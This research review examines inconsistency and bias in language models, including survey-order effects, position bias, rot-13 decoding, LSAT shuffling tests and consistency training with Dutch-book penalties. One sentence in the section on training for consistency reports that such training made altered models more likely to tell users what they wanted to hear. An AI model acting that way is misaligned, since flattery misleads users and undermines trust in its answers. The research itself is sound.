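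1. *Comparison*: give people and models the same questions, and change the questions in the same way.
2. *Retraining*: keep the training text, but change the model's architecture or training objective.
3. *Synthetic text*: train a model on artificial text that contains no human contradictions.
4. *Prediction*: work out from the training task where a model should fail, then look.

### Survey questions

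Surveys are a good place to compare models with people, because researchers have studied for decades how the form of a question sways people's answers. People tend to favour options near the top of a list when they read it themselves, and the last options when an interviewer reads it aloud. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, link such effects to *satisficing*, or settling for a good enough answer. A reader can stop at the first acceptable option, while a listener probably remembers the last options best.

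In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether changes to a question sway models as they sway people. They used nine models, including some from Meta's Llama 2 family and some from OpenAI, and 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of an original and a changed version. Five kinds of change sway people, such as reversing the order of the answers, asking people to agree with a statement, removing the "don't know" option, and adding or removing a middle option. The other three kinds, such as typing errors, make no difference to people.

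The typing errors serve as a control. A model's answers may shift in the human direction when the options are reversed. If they shift just as much after a typing error, the model is probably unstable in general rather than copying a human bias.

None of the nine models behaved like people. Some of their answers moved significantly in the opposite direction from people's, and typing errors also changed their answers. Hasan and colleagues summarise the study as showing that training on human preferences made models less sensitive to changes that sway people and more sensitive to changes that don't. These results are evidence against copying, at least in models of that generation.

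Braun repeated one part of the study with five newer models, from 2024 and early 2025, in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Tjuatja and colleagues had added phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", and a "yes" to such a question can be ambiguous. Braun instead asked both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" about the same statements, mostly about contracts. A consistent model's "yes" answers to the two questions should add up to 100%. These are the results for English, calculated from Braun's counts:

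| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

The counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour "no" whichever way the question is phrased. On these two questions, four of the models answered "yes" too often, as people do, and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. In Polish, all five answered "yes" too often, and the German results were mixed.

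The difference comes from the baseline. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often a model had picked the second option in a neutral version of the question. That works for "Do you agree?", where "no" corresponds to the second option, but for "Do you disagree?" it corresponds to the first. The models may still not share the human habit, since a model that overlooked the "dis" in "disagree" would also say yes too often.

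Rupprecht and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, asking each version of each question 25 times. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. People tend to favor later options when they hear a list but earlier ones when they read it, and the models received the list in writing. But reversing the list also changed the numbers beside the options, so that "very important" moved from 1 to 5. The models may have preferred high numbers rather than late positions.

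Similar averages are weak evidence that a model resembles people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to best represent whichever groups of Americans had the most evenly spread answers, because the models' own answers were close to random. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* adds that a model can match people on each question separately without matching how their answers go together. If half of a population trusts both the police and the courts and the other half trusts neither, a model that answers yes or no at random, with equal odds, would match the average for each question, but its answers to the two questions would be unrelated.

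### Guilt and the order of evidence

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with people on the same six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each case contained a part that suggested guilt and a part that suggested innocence, in either order. People and models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, some only at the end and others also halfway through.

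The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating part came last.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Extra rating halfway | 1.77 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to what came last. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2 than in people and slightly stronger in GPT-4o, so GPT-4o looks similar to people when judged by this effect alone.

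Asking for a rating halfway through affected people and GPT-4o differently. In people, it gave the latest evidence more influence. Their final ratings rose from 5.38 to 5.77 when the incriminating part came last, and fell from 4.54 to 4.00 when it came first. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both cases, from 4.77 to 6.04 when the incriminating part came last and from 3.54 to 4.24 when it came first. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have anchored on its own earlier answer. GPT-5.2's results were between the two, with a clear rise only when the incriminating part came last.

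Models may have learned the order effect from human writing, where later statements often correct earlier ones or draw conclusions from them. The effect may also come from how models weigh nearby text, because reversing the order of the evidence changes how far each piece is from the question. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The models also read English translations while the people read Polish, which makes their results harder to compare.

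### The same text, or text without people in it

One test is to train two different models on the same human text. If only one fails, the text alone can't explain the failure. This was the case for reversed facts, which models trained to fill in blanks could recall and next-token models could not. If both models fail, the cause is less clear, because they may have learned the failure from the text or may share some other limitation.

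Researchers can also train a model on synthetic text. A model can't copy a contradiction that its training text doesn't contain, so a failure that still appears must have another source. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies, and the models failed to reverse facts even though they had no confused human writing to copy.

But researchers who write synthetic text put patterns into it too. The biographies always began with the name, and the failure shrank when some details came before the name. The biographies therefore show that a model can fail without human errors to copy, but not that it would fail regardless of the text's order. If a model trained on synthetic text didn't show a failure, this wouldn't prove that ordinary models copied the failure from people, because a small artificial language lacks many things besides human mistakes.

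### Predicting failures from the training task

McCoy and colleagues started from the task instead of the failures. A model trained to predict text should be good at producing likely text, they reasoned, and this should affect it even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

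When a model decodes a secret message, only one output fits the input, so the first factor should be zero for every other output. A model that has learned the code imperfectly will leave some probability on wrong outputs, so the second factor, how likely each output is in ordinary writing, also matters. Suppose the model estimates the first factor as 0.9 for the right word and 0.1 for a wrong one, but the wrong word is 100 times as likely in ordinary writing. Multiplying the two factors then favors the wrong word by 10 to 0.9.

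The test used *rot-13*, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of sentences from a news site, but only 13% of unlikely sentences, which the researchers made by replacing some words and shuffling the result. The coded inputs were about equally unlikely in both cases, so the difference came from how likely the decoded sentences were.

The theory also predicted which mistakes GPT-4 would make. One rot-13 message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 gave the last word as "own". Rot-13 encodes "l" as "y", so GPT-4 contradicted itself within one sentence by reading "y" as "l" in "building" and as "n" in "own".

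McCoy and colleagues also expected the form of a question to affect models' answers, because models learn from words and not directly from ideas. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% when they were spelled out in lowercase, and 17% when they were spelled out in alternating lowercase and capital letters. Earlier research had already found similar effects, so this expectation was less of a prediction.

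In their 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, a version of OpenAI's o1. It decoded 92% of the rot-13 messages with the most likely text and 47% of those with the least likely. It was much more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely text was no smaller. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

The gap between common and rare versions of a task was smaller for o1-preview than for GPT-4. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1-preview was almost perfect at both, though it needed far more tokens for the second letters. The gap in accuracy returned on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

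These results support the theory, but they don't show that the failures are unique to language models. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people, and they expect people would also turn "owl" into "own". In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle. McCoy and colleagues suspect people share most of the tendencies they studied, but to a lesser degree.

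### Human text without human errors

A model's failure can be unlike any a person would make and still come from human text, which is the hardest objection to separating a model's own failures from copied ones. For example, when GPT-4 decoded messages in which each letter had been moved along the alphabet, it succeeded 82% of the time for shifts of one place and 76% for shifts of three, but only 2% for shifts of two. Someone who can count back one letter and three letters can presumably count back two, so this isn't a human pattern of errors. But it comes from the shifts people choose to use. Textbooks illustrate the code with a shift of one, Julius Caesar used three, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. These were the most common shifts in a large sample of web text, and the only ones that GPT-4 decoded well.

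Exam answer keys could affect which option a model prefers in the same way. If teachers more often make C the right answer, a model could learn to prefer C from people who have no such preference when they take a test. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues found that models trained on the same data favoured different letters. No one in the studies discussed here has counted the answer letters in a model's training text.

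Models may have trouble reversing facts partly because writers usually put names before descriptions, but learning from such text does not necessarily make a learner fail. In experiments by Kahana and by Han and McClelland, people learned material in one order and could still reverse it, unlike the models that Han and McClelland trained on the same statements.

This suggests that the objection can be answered by comparing models with people who have read the same text. Nobody can read trillions of words, but people can easily read fifty invented facts. If people and models both fail, the text may be the cause. If only the models fail, the text may have supplied the pattern, but something in the models turned it into an error.

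### Human-like errors with other causes

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model copied an error from people just because people make it too. Lin warns that similar answers can come from different processes, and gives the example of models that favour the first or last option because of how they distribute attention. Another example is the preference for "Case 1" that Oh and Demberg found in moral dilemmas.

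One can separate the explanations by changing something that should affect only one of them. If people favour the last option they hear because they have forgotten the others, showing them the list in writing should weaken the effect, and it does. If a model favours the last option because it gives more weight to nearby text, moving the list further from the answer or changing how the model encodes position should weaken the effect. If the model copied the preference from people, these changes should matter less, and removing examples of the habit from its training text should matter more. The extra rating in the legal experiment was roughly this kind of test, and it revealed a difference between people and GPT-4o that the order of evidence had hidden.

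### Four tests for each failure

In the table, "no" means that none of the experiments described so far ran the test on that failure.

| Failure | Comparison | Retraining | Synthetic text | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts | Partly: people saw both names | Yes: filling in blanks reduces it | Yes: it still appears | No: theory came later |
| Option order | Partly: only with older findings on people | Partly: some redesigns remove it | No | Partly: theory doesn't say which slot wins |
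| Prompt layout | No | No | No | Partly: capitals in multiplication |
| Ignoring "not" | No | No | No | No |
| Leaning towards "no" in moral advice | Yes: people didn't | Partly: only Llama's chat version did | No | No |
| Contradictory probabilities | Yes: people did worse than GPT-5 | Partly: chat training changes the errors | No | No |
| Order of evidence | Yes: people do it too | No | No | No |
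| Preferring likely text | No | No | No | Yes: it appeared as expected |

The two "partly" entries for chat training are weaker evidence than a true retraining test would give, because chat training adds new text as well as a new objective.

Some of the gaps in the evidence would be easy to fill. Researchers could test whether exam keys cause the preference for certain options by training a small model on artificial questions whose right answers appear equally often in every position and under every letter. If the model still favoured one position, exam keys couldn't be the reason. For negation, researchers could give people the same questions that Yoon and colleagues gave to models.

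## Do larger models, longer reasoning or extra training remove these failures?

A developer who wants fewer contradictions can make a model larger, let it reason for longer, or train it to give consistent answers. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in all of these ways, so comparing GPT-4 with a 2026 model wouldn't show which change helped.

### Larger models

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models on questions from ARC and MMLU in five layouts. They hid different combinations of words in each question and recorded $v$, the log-odds of the right answer given the words that remained. The joint effect of two words $a$ and $b$ is then

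$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}),$$

and the formula extends to larger groups of words. One question asks which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" in the prompt became "ANSWERS", a model switched from dogs to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

A model's sensitivity score is the average of

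$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

over all the joint effects large enough to matter, where $I$ and $I'$ are the same effect under two layouts. It runs from 0 for no change to 2 for an effect that vanishes or changes sign. The scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An effect that grew 4.5-fold would score about 1.27, so even the steadiest model was far from steady on the inside.

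Within each family, larger models had lower sensitivity scores. Almost all instruction-tuned models also scored lower than their base versions, and adding a single worked example to the prompt lowered scores a lot. But nearly all the improvement was in the joint effects of a few words. Joint effects involving most of the question were the least stable, and they barely improved with size. Models that use only part of their weights for each token were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even with similar numbers of weights in use. Many of the largest open models work this way, so the improvement with size may not extend to them. The study also included no frontier models, and its score measures changes inside a model, which don't always change the answer.

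Position bias is less closely related to model size. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* tested models on about 14,000 English MMLU questions. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst slot. The last column averages the gaps in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with 1,425 questions per language.

| Model | Answer only | Answer only, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, other languages |
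|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

The smallest model did worst on average, but when the models gave only an answer, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times the gap of its smaller predecessor. These differences are too large to be due to chance, given the number of English questions.

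Size helped even less when models wrote the questions themselves. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* tested ten models, each of which wrote 200 multiple-choice questions in each of five school subjects. It measured how unevenly each model placed the right answers, from 0 for an even spread to 1.73 for always using the same position. A model that put 85% of its right answers at B or C, split equally, would score 0.70. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71, Qwen3-30B 0.70, Qwen3-4B 0.63, and the older Mistral-7B only 0.26.

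An uneven answer key shows a preference for certain slots when nothing in the task discourages it, but it isn't an inconsistency because it contradicts nothing. When the researchers told the models to spread the right answers roughly evenly, reasoning models improved most. Gemini 3 Pro's bias almost disappeared on two other writing tasks, so it could already balance the answers but didn't do so without the instruction.

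The effect of size on other failures varies with the failure or the measure. GPT-3 failed to reverse invented facts at every size. Older models ignored "not" more often as they grew, while Gemma models ignored it less often. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports similarly poor consistency under negation in every model family it tested. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) sampled 16 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed. The average spread in confidence across paraphrases rose from 0.25 in a Llama model with a billion weights to 0.63 in one with 70 billion, though the paper's appendix lists only 35 facts for this test. The rise seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' result, but a weak model may give scattered answers under every wording, so its confidence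 stays low and varies little.

### Longer reasoning

Asking models to think step by step reduced the gap between slots for six of the eight models in the table, bringing it below three points for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4. It did not reduce the gap for GPT-5.2, which rose to 8.1 points when the prompt also included five worked examples with reasoning. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* calls models trained to reason at length "almost immune" to position bias, but it tested only two such models on multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even with its reasoning mode on, while DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve because it was already quite even with a step-by-step prompt.

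Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the entrance exam for American law schools. Each model answered 77 questions from an exam released after its training data ended and 1,037 older ones, with the options in their original order and then shuffled. No model's accuracy changed significantly on either set. These are the results for the larger set, with the share of changed questions calculated from Ku's counts:

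| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Changed between right and wrong | Same answer in five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
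| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% | 44.6% |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 35.3% |

Ku also showed that any effect of shuffling on the accuracy of the three most accurate models was smaller than two percentage points, which is stronger evidence of stable accuracy than finding no significant difference. The two small models' accuracy also barely changed, but at least a quarter of their answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

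Ku attributes these changes to randomness, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. That argument is weak, since a model that favours one option position would show the same balance if shuffling moved right answers into that position as often as out of it. The repeated runs are better evidence of randomness. With the options in a fixed order, R1 Distill 7B's answers varied across five runs on 64.7% of the questions. When five answers aren't all the same, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ, so two runs without shuffling must disagree on at least 26% of the questions on average. Shuffling may therefore have caused little change beyond what random sampling already caused.

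The evidence that reasoning made the large models stable is weaker. Turning it off lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5%, but Ku never shuffled the options with reasoning off. The two small models had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and wrote it out in the same format, so producing a chain of reasoning is not enough to make a model stable. The exam was also too easy to test the best models' consistency rigorously, since a model that gets 98% right probably has few questions close enough for a preference for one answer position to change its choice.

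Reasoning helps with other failures too. It shrank GPT-5's gap on reversed facts and Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias towards answering "no", and it nearly doubled the share of stacked-negation questions on which GPT-5.4 got every variation right. Results on probabilities are mixed. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of Paleka and colleagues' negation checks and 56% of their paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting sites. The best models of late 2026 are far more coherent, but Potash found that the ones that reasoned longest weren't the most coherent.

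One reason may be that a model can only check its answer against the text in its context. It can compare all the options in a question, but it can't look up the forecast it gave someone else yesterday, so the two forecasts will agree only if it reaches a compatible number from scratch.

### Adjusting the answers afterwards

Paleka and colleagues tried to correct a model's forecasts without changing the model. Their ArbitrageForecaster writes a question related to the one it received, gets the model's forecast for each, and finds the coherent prices at which a bettor would make the largest guaranteed profit. It returns the price for the original question as the adjusted forecast.

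Even this doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for three wordings of the same question. When asked the first, the program pairs it with the second and returns about 0.55. When asked the second, it pairs it with the third and returns about 0.65, so the two answers are still 0.1 apart. Running the program on its own output brings them closer, but each extra round doubles the number of forecasts it needs. Negation is easier because negating a question twice gives back the original, whereas paraphrasing it twice usually produces a new wording.

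With GPT-4o-mini as the forecaster, running the program for up to four rounds made forecasts more consistent on the rules it used. Consistency improved most on negation, then paraphrase, and least on total probability. Using negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on rules the program hadn't used, or more accurate.

This is surprising at first, because a theorem says that the right kind of adjustment always helps. If each forecast in an incoherent set moves to the nearest coherent values, measured by squared distance, the set's total squared error falls whatever happens. Take 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, which become 0.45 and 0.55:

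| | Total error before | Total error after |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The repair is guaranteed to reduce the combined error of the two forecasts, but only by 0.005. It can still make one of them worse, because making them agree adds no information about the world. If the event happens, the error of the forecast for the event itself rises from 0.25 to 0.3025, so a user who asked only about the event would have been better off without the repair.

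In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) found this unevenness when applying a similar repair to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024. Making the probabilities of statements and their negations add up to 100% raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but making paraphrases agree lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%.

### Training for consistency

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. A model may be scored on its answer about an event and on its answer about the event's negation, but not on whether the two are consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is why contradictions persist, and propose also scoring groups of related answers. They would keep the usual accuracy score, since a model can be consistent by always saying the same thing. They also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made deliberately altered models more likely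 to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Training a model to report its confidence well doesn't fill this gap. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers it is 70% sure of are right. A model that is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives 70% to each step of a two-step question and 70% to the whole, its answers are inconsistent, because the whole should get 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

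Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that had further training on human preferences. With the extra training, calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but violations of this multiplication rule grew by 15%. Their other results give less clear support to their claim that such improvements leave incoherence in place. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step improved calibration by 22% and reduced violations of the multiplication rule by 41%, and only its sensitivity to paraphrase stayed about the same. Each comparison used about 200 questions per test.

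A Qwen reasoning model was more confident on a harder question than on an easier one in 31% of cases. Such a pair might be "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" and "Where was Steven Spielberg born?" The figure probably overstates the incoherence, because the easier question gives the model new information. Someone who wrongly thinks that George Lucas directed *Jaws*, and knows where Lucas was born, could be sure of the first answer and unsure of the second without contradiction.

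Dragonevskiy trained models directly against Dutch books. The training penalty was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{profit} + \mu\,(p - t)^2,$$

where the profit is what a bettor could win from two related answers, $p$ is the model's probability for a statement, and $t$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The pairs were either a statement and its negation, or the same statement in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question.

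The last term was essential. Without it, two of the four training runs became coherent but less accurate. Some answers settled at 50%, and others became extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts. Eight of the ten runs that included the term met the stability standard set in advance. The table shows the bettor's guaranteed profit against Qwen2.5-1.5B on statements that weren't in the training data.

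| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit from the two formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and truth term | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported |
| Facts, truth term and betting | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but slightly less coherent. The truth term accounted for some of the improvement on negation, but only the betting penalty improved agreement between the two formats.

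Some of the improvement carried over to things the models weren't trained on. They became more coherent about transitive relations (if A is older than B and B is older than C, A is older than C), although in an earlier run coherence on a rule about conjunctions didn't improve beyond noise. The main results also held in a second model, Phi-3.5, where most of the benefit remained with a new phrase for "not". In a model with 7 billion weights, one of four runs fell to near-chance accuracy on facts, but four more runs with different settings avoided this.

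So far, the tests cover models with up to 7 billion weights and short statements built from templates. Training on ordinary free text is still a proposal, as is having models answer with a range of probabilities when they have no basis for a single number.

### Worn down by computing power, or fixed one at a time?

These results could mean that contradictions are a symptom of limited ability and that more computing power gradually reduces them. They could also mean that each failure goes away only where training or reasoning happens to address it.

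The first reading fits the lower layout sensitivity of larger models, the steady exam results of the strongest ones, and the small incoherence of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On this reading, a more capable model answers more questions correctly and with confidence, so it has fewer near-ties that a layout or a slot can decide. The contradictions would then become rarer without the underlying bias weakening, and they should return on harder questions.

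The second reading explains more of the irregularities. GPT-5.2 spread its answers fairly evenly across slots in English but not in Chinese. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost free of bias in yes-or-no moral questions until Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Gemini 3 Pro spread its answers out only when instructed to. Qwen 3.5 4B, a reasoning model, couldn't reverse newly learned facts when it had no room to reason.

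Dragonevskiy gives a mathematical reason why scale might never remove some contradictions. Suppose the writers of a training text are evenly split on a claim, but believers write 70% of the formal text and doubters write 70% of the informal text. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a 70% probability after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. A bettor can then buy from the model, for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, sell it back for 0.70, and keep 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. A larger model can't do better, because this one already predicts the text perfectly. The proof covers only next-token training, though. Chat models also get a good deal of other training, which could teach them to ignore the style of a question.

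The second reading seems closer to the evidence, although "one at a time" is too strong. Reasoning helps with several failures that nobody trained it to fix, and in Dragonevskiy's work, performance on transitive relations improved without training on them. Pres and colleagues also accept that ordinary training could produce consistency if a model were large enough and its data varied enough, though they doubt that much more data is available.

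Comparing small and large models on questions where both are equally unsure could show whether the large model's bias is weaker or just hidden by its greater knowledge. Li and colleagues compared Jev and Qwen in much the same way, at similar probabilities. If the large model still changed its answer less often when the options moved, its bias would be weaker. Ku's test could also be repeated, with reasoning on and off, on questions that the best models get right only 60% of the time.

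The most informative experiment would be to train models of several sizes to obey half of the known consistency rules, then test them on the other half. If more of the training transferred to the untrained rules in larger models, scale would make consistency training more general. If it didn't, developers would have to find each kind of contradiction and train against it separately.
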